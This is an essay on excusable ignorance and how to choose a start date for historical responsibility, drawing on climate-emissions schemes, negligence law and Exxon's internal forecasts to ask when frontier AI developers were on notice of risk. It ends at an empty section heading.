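# Excusable ignorance and the start date for counting responsibility for AI risk

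## What a start date does, and why climate schemes chose 1990

When many parties have contributed to a problem, one way to divide the cost of dealing with it is by past contribution, so that those who did more to cause it pay more. Climate policy has well-developed schemes of this kind. Researchers add up the greenhouse gases that each country has emitted, and governments argue over how far the totals should determine each country's share of the cost. Any such total needs a start date, the day from which a party's conduct counts toward its share. Earlier conduct falls in the excused period and does not count.

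The most common start date for counting emissions is 1990, and the usual argument for it is that earlier emitters could not have been expected to know what they were doing to the climate. A similar date may come to matter for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Many researchers think that building these systems imposes grave risks on people who have no say in it. If the firms and countries that build them are ever to share the cost of those risks according to their contributions, someone will have to decide when contributions start to count. The main candidates are the early warnings that mathematicians and computer scientists gave between 1951 and 2014, the open letters of 2015, and the 2023 statement whose signatories ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

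Climate is a good place to begin because people debating it have already made most of the arguments about start dates, and because the basis for choosing 1990 is weaker than its popularity suggests.

### The orange pip

Kingston's *Climate justice and temporally remote emissions* borrows an example from the political philosopher David Miller. A walker on a mountain path spits an orange pip over the edge, setting off a rockslide that does harm below. Hardly anyone would hold the walker morally responsible. According to Kingston, this is because he did not know that the pip would cause harm and could not have been expected to know, since nothing about the mountainside showed how unstable it was.

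The first walker's ignorance is excusable ignorance, which means not knowing that one's conduct causes harm or risk, when one could not reasonably have been expected to know. If a second walker passes a sign warning of loose rock without reading it, he also doesn't know what his pip will do, but he is at fault for not knowing. His is culpable ignorance, which comes from failing to look, ask or listen when one should have. The sign put him on notice, as anyone is who knows of a risk or could reasonably be expected to know of it. So a start date that rests on ignorance is a claim about when notice began.

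The pip example concerns blame, so extending it to costs requires a further principle. Butt (2016), in *Historical Emissions*, quotes the political theorist Derek Bell's view that someone who is excusably ignorant of the consequences of her actions should not be liable for the costs of those consequences. The example alone does not establish this, because one can agree that the walker did nothing wrong and still think he should help to clear the road. As Butt explains, Miller himself separates moral responsibility from remedial responsibility, which is a duty to put a bad situation right or pay for it, and which need not imply blame.

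Simon Caney, another philosopher whom Butt quotes, gives a reason for extending the excuse to costs. He finds it "extremely harsh" to charge people for something they could not have anticipated, and objects that such a charge is based only on the interests of the people who would receive the money, without regard for the position of those who would pay it. That is a serious reason, though not a conclusive one, and under rival principles (strict liability, or making the beneficiaries pay) ignorance would not determine who pays. A start date based on knowledge is useful only to someone who accepts Bell's principle, even partly, and that person has to find the date.

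### How an index turns the past into a bill

A capacity-responsibility index is a formula that sets each party's share of a burden from its ability to pay and its past contribution to the problem. Baer, Athanasiou and Kartha (2007), in *The Right to Development in a Climate Constrained World*, worked one out in full and named it the Greenhouse Development Rights framework. The formula and figures here come from the edition of November 2007; a revised second edition followed in 2008. The calculation begins with individuals. Anyone with an income below $9,000 a year, adjusted for purchasing power, owes nothing. A country's capacity, C, is all the income that its residents have above that line. Its responsibility, R, is the carbon dioxide it has emitted from fossil fuels since 1990, leaving out the emissions that go with consumption below the same line. The two combine as

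RCI = R^a × C^b, where a + b = 1.

RCI stands for Responsibility and Capacity Indicator. In the reference case, a is 0.4 and b is 0.6. The greater weight on capacity reflects the view that it is less fair to charge a poor country extra for high emissions than to charge a rich country extra despite low ones.

The United States had 37.0% of the world's responsibility and 31.8% of its capacity, by the paper's count. Raising the first figure to the power 0.4 and the second to the power 0.6, then multiplying the results, gives about 33.8. The paper's result is 34.3% because its index is built up from the spread of incomes within each country. China, with 6.6% of responsibility and 7.1% of capacity, comes out at 7.0%. If the whole climate effort cost 1% of gross world product, the United States would owe $212 billion a year and China $43 billion, in 2005 dollars.

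The start date enters this formula in one place only, through R. That has two consequences, and both are easy to miss.

The exponent a determines how much the start date matters. The date has no effect when a is zero, because countries then pay according to wealth alone, but it can greatly change what each country pays when a is one.

The choice of start date also does not change the total cost. Baer and colleagues divide the whole cost, including any due to coal burned in 1900, in proportions based partly on emissions since 1990. Kingston objects that charging everything to recent polluters would make newly industrialised countries pay for more than they caused. The 2007 index does this only partly, since it gives capacity the larger weight, but the objection applies to its responsibility term, R. Early conduct is "excused" in the sense that it does not raise a party's own share, but somebody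 still pays for its effects.

### Why 1990

Baer and colleagues are candid about the history, and their history sits awkwardly with their date. They note that the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius identified the potential risks of global warming in 1896, that some university courses taught the subject in the 1940s, and that the administration of President Lyndon Johnson recognised the risks in studies of the 1960s. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific assessment body, published its first report. In the authors' telling, this made the risks "widely and publicly evident". They add at once that some people, advisers to an American president among them, had known for much longer. (Some fossil-fuel companies also had private knowledge, which raises a problem of its own.)

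At first nations did nothing out of simple ignorance, which the authors regard as "entirely excusable". Then scientists and officials raised the dangers, governments mostly dismissed them, and inaction gradually became a choice to go on emitting and accept the consequences. The authors identify no single year when this happened, but they need one for their calculations. They choose 1990 on the grounds that earlier emissions were "usually (though not always) made in ignorance rather than by deliberate policy".

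The claim that emitters before 1990 were excusably ignorant is about most emitters, and it fits the general public of 1989 much better than the United States government of 1989. From 1990, many more people could be expected to know. Because a start date of this kind marks when everyone had notice, it excludes a few extra decades of emissions by the parties who had notice first. One could defend this as a burden that comes with a simple rule, but the best-informed parties don't bear that burden.

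Kingston accepts the excuse but is not committed to 1990 either. He reports the IPCC's 1990 statement that it was "certain" human emissions were substantially raising the concentrations of greenhouse gases, but notes that major scientific meetings were discussing human effects on the climate as early as 1970. He thinks any date for the end of excusable ignorance must be a crude approximation, because people around the world did not all come under a duty to know at the same moment. For most of his argument he avoids choosing a date and speaks only of "ignorance-era emissions". The IPCC's certainty, in the sentence Kingston quotes, was about the amount of gas in the air, which is an intermediate step between emissions and harm.

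Other writers have gone much further in both directions. Butt reports that the philosopher Axel Gosseries considers 1840, 1896, 1967, 1990 and 1995, a spread of more than 150 years. The disagreement is only partly about history. Nobody disputes that Arrhenius published in 1896, but people disagree about whether one scientist's paper is enough to put a coal-burning nation on notice.

Some schemes avoid the question. Kingston counts Brazil's 1997 proposal among the approaches that look back to the industrial revolution. The team behind the 2007 index, joined by Eric Kemp-Benedict, later changed its position and let users choose. In the Stockholm Environment Institute's online *Climate Equity Reference Calculator*, users set both the start date for historical responsibility and the weight of responsibility against capacity. The developers state that the tool produces no single correct result,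 which is a fair description of the debate but very little help to a negotiator who wants a number.

The 1990 start date has probably lasted partly for reasons unrelated to ignorance. The climate convention of 1992 uses 1990 as the level to which developed countries should aim to return their emissions, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set its targets as cuts below 1990 levels. The available data also favor the date. *The Start Matters* (Liu and Zhang, 2024) draws on one series that covers all the Kyoto gases from 1990, another that begins in 1970, and a third that reaches back to 1850 but covers only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. A diplomat could choose 1990 because treaties and datasets already used it, without holding any view about what emitters in 1975 ought to have known. The argument from ignorance adds a moral reason to these practical ones, but it is hard to tell how much support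 the date would have had for that reason alone.

### What moves when the date moves

Liu and Zhang tried to measure how much the choice of start date matters. Their carbon dioxide series from 1850 suits this best because it uses the same source and the same gas throughout. They give each country's running total for 1990 and 2020, and the difference is what the country emitted after 1990. The amounts below are in millions of tonnes.

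| Country | 1850–2020 | Up to and including 1990 | After 1990 | Share in the excused period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 416,729 | 249,045 | 167,684 | 60% |
| China | 237,880 | 43,405 | 194,476 | 18% |
| Russia | 115,792 | 66,516 | 49,276 | 57% |
| Germany | 92,376 | 66,552 | 25,824 | 72% |
| United Kingdom | 74,581 | 59,124 | 15,457 | 79% |
| Japan | 65,644 | 28,814 | 36,830 | 44% |

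Total American emissions since 1850 are about 1.75 times China's, but since the end of 1990 they are about 0.86 times China's. The choice of start date therefore changes which country has the larger total. It can also change the order of two rich countries. Britain has emitted more than Japan since 1850 but well under half as much since the end of 1990, because almost four-fifths of Britain's emissions came before then.

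In general, a start date helps parties that made most of their contribution early. How much it helps depends on the fraction of a party's total that came before the date, not on the size of the total. The 1990 date also excuses China's earlier emissions, some 43 billion tonnes, but these are a small part of its record.

Moving the start from 1850 to the end of 1990 roughly halves the American emissions total relative to the Chinese one, but it would change the bill by less. The 2007 formula raises responsibility to the power 0.4, so with capacity held fixed, that halving cuts the American index relative to the Chinese one by about a quarter. This is a rough calculation because it omits the large adjustment for people below the income line. Baer and colleagues calculate that China produced 13.8% of the world's emissions from 1990 to 2005 but bears only 6.6% of the responsibility, because so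 many of its people were poor. The start date is one of several choices that affect a country's bill, and it doesn't always have the largest effect.

The same table can be used to test the slope that Baer and colleagues described and then set aside. If a scheme discounted tonnes from before 1991 instead of excluding them, the United States and China would come out level when each early tonne counted for about 13% of a later one. At any higher weight, the United States would be ahead again. China's larger share on the 1990 count therefore depends on treating the earlier ignorance as almost completely excusable. The history of presidential advisers and scientific meetings makes that hard to maintain for the American government in the last decades of the period. A flat discount is still crude, because it treats 1880 like 1980. Weights that rose over time would fit the history better but would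 be much harder to negotiate.

Liu and Zhang themselves reject this. They state that 1990 is "not a correct starting point", warn against manipulating the length of the series, and recommend a baseline as early as the start of the industrial revolution, which they describe as the scientific indicator of responsibility. They have a good case on the physics, because the main gases stay in the air for a very long time and have the same effect whatever the emitter knew. But measurement can establish only how much each country added. Bell's principle addresses whether a country should pay for what it added in good faith, and a longer data series cannot settle that. Liu and Zhang need a principle of their own to do so. They invoke two familiar ones, that polluters should pay and that beneficiaries should, but they do not consider the excuse from ignorance as an objection to the first.

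### The same question for AI

All these climate schemes rest on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has a duty to act, but not the same duty. Some writers have proposed applying it to AI, most directly in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a programme led jointly by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The report objects that developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens but have little influence on decisions. It recommends sharing responsibility according to each country's level of development, technological capacity and "governance foundation", with the leading developers responsible for assessing and governing the risks of frontier models, and cites the climate convention as the precedent.

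The World Internet Conference follows only half of the precedent, though. The three criteria all describe a country's current position and leave out its past actions. In the index, this keeps C and drops R, which is the same as setting a to zero. Such a scheme doesn't need a start date, and the report does not give one.

Ray (2022), in *Common but Different Futures*, recalls that developing nations rallied behind the principle because they held industrialised nations responsible for the greenhouse gases already in the air. But she wants to apply an overhauled version of it to AI's carbon footprint, meaning the energy that data centres use and the resulting emissions. That would involve counting tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the existing arguments about 1990 would apply more or less unchanged. In her summary of the proposal, she gives no start date and does not address the risk that AI systems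 themselves might cause a catastrophe.

Neither of these proposals sets a start date for responsibility for AI risk. A published scheme that does may exist, but none is easy to find.

A scheme based only on ability to pay avoids all the difficulties described so far, and ability to pay is easier to measure than past contribution. But such a scheme treats a company that has spent years advancing frontier AI the same as an equally rich company that has just entered the field, or one that stayed out because it took the warnings seriously. Anyone who finds that unfair will want to give R some weight, which requires a start date.

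The climate date is of limited help here. Frontier AI has no treaty with a baseline year that everyone already uses, so the argument from notice would have to justify the date on its own. It is also less obvious what to count than it is with tonnes of gas. One candidate is the computation that developers use to train their models, but this has grown so steeply that the share used before any given start date could be very different from the share of Britain's or America's emissions that came before 1990. And in the pip example the rocks have already come down, whereas much of what people fear from frontier AI has not happened, so the burden is largely the cost of preventing and insuring against a possible harm. A developer can know that it is running a risk long before anyone can show that the risk was real, so notice of a risk might begin earlier than notice of a harm would.

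Some people deny that frontier AI imposes any grave risk, in which case there is no special burden to divide and no need for a start date. Kingston responds to the same doubt about climate change by inviting unconvinced readers to treat his argument as hypothetical. A sceptic about AI can likewise consider when responsibility for such a risk would begin if it existed. The doubt is harder to set aside when the question turns to evidence, because a developer who found the early warnings unconvincing may have had good reasons at the time.

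## Deciding what must have been known

The proposed start dates for climate responsibility are so far apart partly because "could have been expected to know" can mean several things. Kingston uses that wording to define the excuse, but he ends the era of ignorance when people "should have suspected" the harm. Suspicion takes much less evidence than knowledge, so the second wording ends the excuse earlier.

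Most positions in this debate use one of four standards. The table starts with the standard that is hardest to meet for anyone who wants to hold a past emitter responsible, and gives a rough date when each might have been met for climate change.

| What the party must have had | Rough date for climate |
|---|---|
| Knowledge that it was breaking a rule | 2008, when the Kyoto Protocol's first targets began to bind |
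| Knowledge that harm would follow | The 1990s, after the first IPCC report |
| Reason to suspect a serious risk | The 1960s or 1970s, when government studies and scientific meetings took up the subject |
| Reason to investigate | 1896, when Arrhenius published |

Anyone setting a start date for frontier AI therefore has to choose a standard before arguing about who published what and when.

### When not knowing is a fault

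A party can have reason to suspect or investigate a risk while knowing nothing about it. Holding such a party responsible makes sense only if its ignorance was culpable, and philosophers disagree about when ignorance is culpable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, a gym worker who presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill with Mary standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. John did not know what the button did, but he may have caused his own ignorance, perhaps by throwing away the instruction booklet unread when he started the job or by ignoring a warning sign above the button. In 1983 the philosopher Holly Smith used the term "benighting act" for an act or omission by which someone causes his own later ignorance. An AI developer might commit one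 by cancelling a study of a risk, or by never asking for one.

Most philosophers hold that ignorance of this kind does not excuse, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Smith among those who have questioned this. One could think John is to blame for throwing away the booklet but not also for the broken arm. On this view, a developer that never looked into a risk would be responsible for its poor research but not for the risk it went on to impose, which would matter for sharing costs.

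Michael Zimmerman, in 1997, and Gideon Rosen, in 2004, argued that far less ignorance is culpable than people suppose. They start from the idea that nobody is to blame for an act without being aware that it is wrong. John's ignorance is then culpable only if he knew, when he threw away the booklet, that he ought to keep it. If he did not know that, blaming him requires tracing his ignorance to an earlier lapse, where the same condition applies, and eventually to something he did while believing that he should not do it. Few mistakes can be traced to such an act, so if the argument works, most ordinary blame for ignorant wrongdoing is unwarranted. Zimmerman and Rosen extend the excuse to moral ignorance. Someone who knows that he will hurt another person, but sincerely thinks it permissible, has the same defence as John.

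William FitzPatrick rejected this conclusion in 2008. His example is Mr. Potter, a businessman who ruins people by methods he considers aggressive but fair. Potter has never knowingly avoided the truth about his conduct. FitzPatrick thinks he is still culpable if he could reasonably have been expected to learn better, given his abilities and opportunities, and if vices such as arrogance, dismissiveness or laziness explain why he didn't. Neil Levy replied that this expectation is unreasonable. Potter sees criticism of his conduct as irrelevant and does not recognise his vices as vices, so from his point of view he has no reason to reconsider.

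Levy's reply is a stronger objection to blaming Potter than to making him pay, because all these arguments are about blame, and asking someone to pay a share of a cost need not imply blame. Zimmerman and Rosen's condition is also hard to use for setting a start date. Rosen doubts that anyone can find out whether a given act meets it, since that would require knowing what a person believed at a particular moment. A start date has to rest on facts that outsiders can check, such as what people had published and who had read it. FitzPatrick's condition comes closer to meeting this requirement, because opportunities to learn leave records.

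Alexander Guerrero offered a way to avoid much of this dispute in 2007. He argued that someone who is unsure whether an act is permissible, and sees that it might be seriously wrong, can be to blame for going ahead even if they are not at fault for being unsure. On this view, a critic needs to show only that a developer was aware of a real chance of serious harm and carried on without restraint. The critic does not also need to show that the developer was at fault for its ignorance.

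Merely having reason to investigate is a weaker basis for a charge, because it matters what the investigation would have found. If John's booklet had not mentioned the button, reading it would have left him just as ignorant, and we could hardly blame the broken arm on his laziness. Likewise, a failure to look into a risk should start the count only from when looking would have turned up good grounds for concern.

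### Does liability have to wait for laws?

Some philosophers think that knowing about the harm does not make a country liable for its emissions unless those emissions also broke a legitimate legal rule in force at the time. Göran Duus-Otterström named this the laws-before-liability principle. He calculates that if such rules began only in 2008, countries could avoid liability for as much as 124 billion tonnes of carbon (about 450 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide) that a 1990 start date would count.

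Bou-Habib (2019), in *Climate Justice and Historical Responsibility*, defends a version of this based on governments' ignorance of their own fair limits, rather than of the science. A government in 1995 could know that emissions were warming the planet and still be unable to work out how much it was entitled to emit. To do so, it needed to know how much the whole world could safely emit and how to divide that total fairly, and people disagreed deeply about both. Once a legitimate institution sets binding targets, each country has a new duty to comply and can easily tell whether it is doing so. Bou-Habib makes an exception for countries whose emissions were so clearly excessive that they could not have been in doubt, but he thinks there were few. He concludes that countries should share the burden mainly according to wealth, which in the 2007 index means setting the exponent on responsibility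 close to zero.

The argument is easy to apply to AI. A developer in 2016 could say that nobody had told it how much work on more capable systems was too much, or how much safety research it owed in return. If Bou-Habib's reasoning applies, the developer's conduct would count toward its responsibility only once binding rules for frontier models came into force.

Carmen Pavel's version goes further, because she thinks there was no limit for the early emitters to know about. Pollution is a side effect of useful activities like heating homes and running factories, so a community has to weigh people's interest in those activities against their interest in not being harmed. There are many defensible ways to do this, and Pavel argues that until the community chooses one through a legitimate process, there is no fact about how much pollution is too much. Duus-Otterström calls this the conventionalist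 version. It applies to AI at least as well as to carbon, because people expect benefits from AI and disagree about how to weigh them against the dangers.

Duus-Otterström has two replies, and he intends both to work even if law is as important as his opponents believe.

He argues first from recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A country that emitted far more per person than most others had reason to suspect it was exceeding its fair share, even if nobody could tell it exactly what that share was. If it did nothing about this, or increased its emissions further, it risked wronging other people. Not knowing where the limit lies is a reason to stay well below it. This seems to me a sufficient answer to Bou-Habib, who already accepts that there was a limit.

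Pavel could respond that nobody can risk crossing a line that does not exist. Duus-Otterström asks her to suppose that everyone knows a fair process will soon prohibit a certain level of emissions. It would seem wrong to emit at that level in the meantime, although no rule yet forbids it. Pavel might object that nobody can predict what such a process will decide, but that would make her argument one about ignorance, and the charge of recklessness would apply to it too. She could instead insist that the wrong begins on the day the rule is made, but then she needs to explain why that day matters so much when everyone could see the rule coming.

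The other reply uses an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people have a duty to help set up just institutions that do not yet exist, at least when they can do so with little sacrifice. A country can know whether it has taken reasonable steps towards climate rules much more easily than it can know its fair share of the atmosphere. A country that blocked a treaty so that it could keep emitting therefore cannot use the lack of a treaty as an excuse. Duus-Otterström compares it to thieves who prevent a law against theft from being passed and are still liable for stealing. A country's emissions can also breach the duty directly if cutting them would have made regulation more likely, the country knew or should have known this, the cuts were affordable, and it did nothing else to make up for failing to cut them. A developer that fought safety rules to keep training larger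 models would be in a similar position to the country that blocked the treaty.

Both replies have a drawback, as Duus-Otterström acknowledges, because they mean that liability no longer rises neatly with the amount emitted. Two countries with the same emissions can owe different shares because one was more reckless or did more to obstruct a treaty. The same would apply to two developers that had used the same amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An index that adds up all contributions after a start date ignores such differences. It can still be defended as an approximation if larger contributions generally meant larger risks, but its defenders have to argue that they did.

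It may also seem unfair to charge people under rules made after the event. Duus-Otterström points out that the objection to retroactive law applies mostly to criminal punishment, and that governments in the 1990s knew a future treaty might take their emissions into account. Only the first point helps much with AI, because developers in the mid-2010s had no comparable treaty negotiations from which to learn that their work might later affect what they owed.

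### A path not fully under control

A charge of recklessness is unfair if the signs of danger were too weak, so the start date for responsibility depends partly on how strong those signs had to be. For climate, Alexa Zellentin has defended one of the earliest start dates. In a 2014 passage that Butt quotes, she argues that even the first industrialists had "some indication that industrialisation posed environmental threats", and so could have been expected to know that they were on a path they did not fully control and whose effects they could not foresee.

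This standard is easy to meet. The builders of the first railways were also on a path they did not fully control, and so was almost everyone who introduced an important technology. The environmental threats an early factory owner could see, such as smoke and fouled rivers, were different in kind from global warming. Philosophers disagree about whether that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one camp that requires people to have foreseen the specific kind of harm that occurred, and another that requires only that they believed someone would get hurt. Zellentin needs something like the second view.

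Zellentin's later chapter is more cautious. She says in *Climate change and international ethics* that negligence or recklessness can create a duty to put things right, but that moral theory has not settled how much knowledge or risk is enough. Her earlier argument may fit AI better than it fits coal. Many AI warnings were about the loss of control itself, so a developer who read them would have learned of the specific harm that people feared, though the warnings may not have given good enough reasons to fear it.

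### How courts weigh a small chance

In negligence law, a person is liable for harm that he knew of or should have known of. Legal Planet's *Fair Compensation for Climate Damage* (2018) describes this as an objective standard, because it depends on what a reasonable person could foresee and not on what the defendant believed. It dates the point at which climate damage met this standard to 1990 at the latest, since by then there was enough concern for governments to start negotiating.

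Following common industry practice is also not enough to meet the reasonable person standard. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), which applies the duty of care to frontier AI, cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs did not carry one, but the court still found a breach, because a receiver would have cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. On this reasoning, a developer could not defend itself by showing that its competitors spent equally little on safety.

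Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, turned the comparison into a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. If B is the burden of taking a precaution, P the probability of an accident and L the loss it would cause, failing to take the precaution is negligent when

B < P × L.

Precautions rarely remove a danger completely, so P should be the amount by which the precaution would lower the probability of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that kills a million people, and that a $200 million safety programme would halve that chance. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the total loss is $10 trillion. The programme then prevents an expected loss of $500 million, which is more than it costs, so leaving it out is negligent.

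| Loss if it happens | Chance without the programme | Expected loss that halving the chance prevents | Is omitting a $200 million programme negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion (a million deaths) | 1 in 10,000 | $500 million | Yes |
| $10 trillion (a million deaths) | 1 in 1 million | $5 million | No |
| $80 quadrillion (8 billion deaths) | 1 in 1 million | $40 billion | Yes |
| $80 quadrillion (8 billion deaths) | 1 in 1 billion | $40 million | No |

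For the smaller catastrophe, the answer changes at a chance of 1 in 25,000. This break-even figure is useful because nobody has a reliable value for P. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes the risks of AI as Knightian uncertainty, in which both the probability and severity of a harm are unknown. A developer in that position can't calculate P × L, but it may still be able to judge whether the evidence allows it to put the chance below 1 in 25,000.

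The formula also gives different answers for different precautions. If halving the risk required a delay that cost $100 billion in lost income and lost benefits to users, the break-even chance for the same catastrophe would be 1 in 50. After the same warning, a developer could therefore have a duty to pay for safety research years before anyone had a duty to stop building.

### Would everyone be on notice of everything?

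The lower half of the table shows a problem with this reasoning. When the loss is human extinction, the $200 million programme is worth its cost at any chance above 1 in 200 million. No one can tell a chance that small from one a thousand times smaller. Anyone who tells a frightening enough story would seem to put every listener on notice, however little reason there is to believe it. The start date for AI would be the date of the first such story, and every other new technology would have a start date too.

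Courts avoid this result partly by asking first whether a risk was real enough for a reasonable person to take seriously. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit out of a ground had injured a woman in the road outside. Balls had been hit out of the ground only about six times in some thirty years, and the House of Lords found that the club could ignore so small a risk. In *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1967), oil from a ship caught fire in Sydney Harbour. The risk of fire was again small, but the ship's engineer should have been aware of it and could have stopped the leak at no cost, so the Privy Council held the shipowner's side liable. Even a small risk can therefore require a cheap precaution, as long as there is some evidence of the risk.

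A second answer is that for any story without evidence, someone can tell an equally extreme one in the other direction, for example that abandoning AI research would leave humanity without the one tool that could stop a future plague. If neither story has any support, there is no reason to think one more probable than the other, and together they give no guidance. Favoring one requires evidence, or at least a believable account of how the harm would come about.

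I think these answers defeat the objection in its general form, but part of it still stands because they don't establish how much evidence is needed before people may no longer ignore a risk. A sceptic can reasonably complain that very large losses make it tempting to require too little. The safest course is to decide whether a risk was credible before multiplying its probability by the size of the loss. If informed people put the chance of catastrophe from AI at several per cent, the problem of tiny probabilities hardly arises, and the argument is about whether their estimates deserve trust.

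### Knowledge at the time, in two recent legal texts

The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without any need to prove fault, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An exception for ignorance, the development-risk defence, lets a manufacturer escape liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product went on the market or while the manufacturer still controlled it. Member states have some freedom to restrict this defence. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

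Two features of this defence are useful for setting a start date. First, the company's own knowledge is irrelevant. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice, interpreting the same defence in the older directive of 1985, held that the standard is the most advanced knowledge that existed, provided it was accessible. The Court's adviser in that case gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer could not be expected to find. Second, the period of control matters, because a developer that keeps updating a model may have to respond to discoveries made after its release. The directive is limited as a model for sharing costs, since it compensates people for damage after it occurs but not for being exposed to a risk.

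The International Court of Justice delivered a unanimous advisory opinion on climate duties on 23 July 2025 (ClientEarth, 2026). High-emitting countries had argued that the climate treaties alone determined their obligations, but the Court held that a general duty under customary international law to prevent significant environmental harm also applied. This weakens any claim that responsibility could begin only once a treaty existed. It does not refute the laws-before-liability principle, because a customary duty is also law.

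According to Columbia Law School's *The Evasion of Historical Responsibility* (2025), the Court distinguished between when states' obligations came into existence and when science had advanced far enough to make the harm foreseeable. It settled neither date, on the ground that the dates matter only when someone seeks to establish the responsibility of particular states. It was also reserved about vulnerable countries' proposal to treat decades of emissions as a single continuing or composite act, which would make the exact date of breach less important. A similar problem arises in AI when a company trains a model before the start date and continues to sell it afterwards.

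Judge Yusuf, who criticised the opinion as too formalistic and wanted the Court to take history more seriously, was more definite and appears to place knowledge of the harm in the 1980s. As Columbia Law School observes, this would still limit claims for past emissions to roughly the last forty years.

### Four questions for any proposed date

Reason to suspect a serious risk is the most defensible of the four standards for dividing costs, as opposed to assigning blame. Requiring a broken rule rewards parties that blocked rules, and requiring knowledge of harm would excuse almost everyone until a catastrophe had happened. Requiring only a reason to investigate would hold some people responsible who would have found nothing if they had investigated.

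The four questions below turn that standard into a test. The test is an original proposal and has no authority from any court or treaty. A warning that does well on all four questions gives good grounds for a start date. A warning that names a harm but offers little support for it creates at most a duty to investigate further.

1. Which harm was named? A general remark that a technology may have unwelcome effects is too vague to tell anyone what to guard against. Arrhenius is a useful case, because he explained how burning coal would warm the planet but expected the result to be a more pleasant climate. His readers learned of an effect without being warned of a harm.

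2. Was there a mechanism or evidence behind it? This is the protection against frightening stories. A mechanism is an account of how the harm would come about, step by step, that experts can examine and criticise. Evidence might be an experiment, or an accident on a smaller scale.

3. Did it reach those who would be charged, and how far did experts dissent? A warning in an obscure journal may reach no one who could act on it. Dissent matters because a developer that examined a warning and rejected it for reasons many experts shared was not reckless, even if those experts later turned out to be wrong. Dissent from a small minority, or from people whose income depended on the answer, offers much less protection.

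4. Could they reasonably have acted on it? Here the cost of the precaution counts, along with whether anyone knew of one that would work. A developer might truthfully say that stopping would only have handed the lead to a competitor. It would still have to explain why it did not pay for safety research, which it could have done without stopping.

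## Deciding whose knowledge counts

A warning can reach one company decades before it reaches the public. A cost-sharing scheme can count every party's conduct from a single public date, or it can give each party its own start date based on when that party had notice. A single date is easier to apply, but it leaves out what the parties who knew earlier did before that date. Separate dates fit excusable ignorance better, because ignorance excuses only the party that was ignorant. But somebody has to find out what each party knew, usually from documents that the party would prefer to keep private.

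### What the oil companies knew

Humble Oil, now part of ExxonMobil, knew of the danger to the climate in 1957, according to research cited in the Prindle Institute's *Climate Change and the Defense of Ignorance*. The industry's American trade body had the same information a year later. By the 1980s, oil companies were spending millions of dollars to protect their own assets, for example by redesigning rigs to allow for rising seas, so they can hardly claim that they had no reason to suspect a danger.

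What Humble Oil knew in 1957 is not evidence of what a cement works or a foreign ministry knew, so the Prindle Institute goes too far in concluding that nobody who helped to create the climate crisis can plead ignorance. But Humble Oil's knowledge does make it hard to see why its successor should benefit from a 1990 start date.

The most exact evidence comes from Exxon's own forecasts. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists. They found 16 temperature projections in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003. Exxon's scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections and took the other four from other researchers.

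Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. They measured both warming per decade and warming relative to the change in radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases add to the climate system. A good climate model can still give a wrong temperature if its user guesses future emissions badly, and the second measure allows for this. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between forecast and observation included zero.

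Ten of the 16 projections passed on warming per decade, and 12 passed on the forcing measure. Some graphs contained several projections for different emission scenarios. When the researchers counted each graph or table as one forecast, 10 of 12 passed on warming per decade and 9 of 12 on the forcing measure. Their headline range of 63% to 83% runs from the lowest to the highest of these pass rates. The average forecast was 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as in independent academic and government models.

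They also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% means perfect agreement and anything below zero means a forecast of no warming would have done better. Exxon's own models averaged 72% on warming per decade. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Exxon's earliest projection, from 1977, predicted too much warming and scored below zero on the forcing measure.

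Notice depends on whether Exxon had good reason to take its forecasts seriously at the time. The scores alone do not establish this, because nobody at Exxon in 1982 could have known how accurate the forecasts would prove. The internal record is strong evidence, however, since Exxon circulated one of the better projections widely among its managers that year, in a briefing marked as proprietary. Two of the three researchers who scored the forecasts have given expert input to lawsuits against the industry, but the team tested published numbers with a standard method that others can repeat.

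The comparison with independent models also shows that Exxon knew about as much as university scientists did, and it published some of its results, so it is hard to call this secret knowledge. A competitor that ran no models could have read the same journals. The memos are valuable mainly because they rule out the defence that the science had not reached the company. Exxon stood out for its public position. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, was still denying that anyone had "sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions".

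### Can individuals stay ignorant for longer?

Separate dates can also be later than the public one. In *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Individual Excusable Ignorance after 1990* (2017), the philosopher Joachim Wündisch argues that individual emitters, unlike governments, may be able to claim excusable ignorance after 1990 and even well into the future. He thinks this can apply even to highly educated people with almost unlimited access to reports and data, and he rejects the objection that expert testimony should have been enough to inform them.

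A person can know that the world's emissions are dangerous without knowing that their own drive to work does any harm, and philosophers still disagree about whether it does. A government doesn't have this difficulty, because it controls a large share of the total and can employ people to read the reports.

On this reasoning, a frontier laboratory resembles the government because it makes a large contribution, employs experts in the relevant science, and decides for itself whether to build the next system. Chatbot subscribers are more like Wündisch's individual emitters, and a scheme could leave them out even though their money helps fund development.

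### What the heads of AI laboratories wrote

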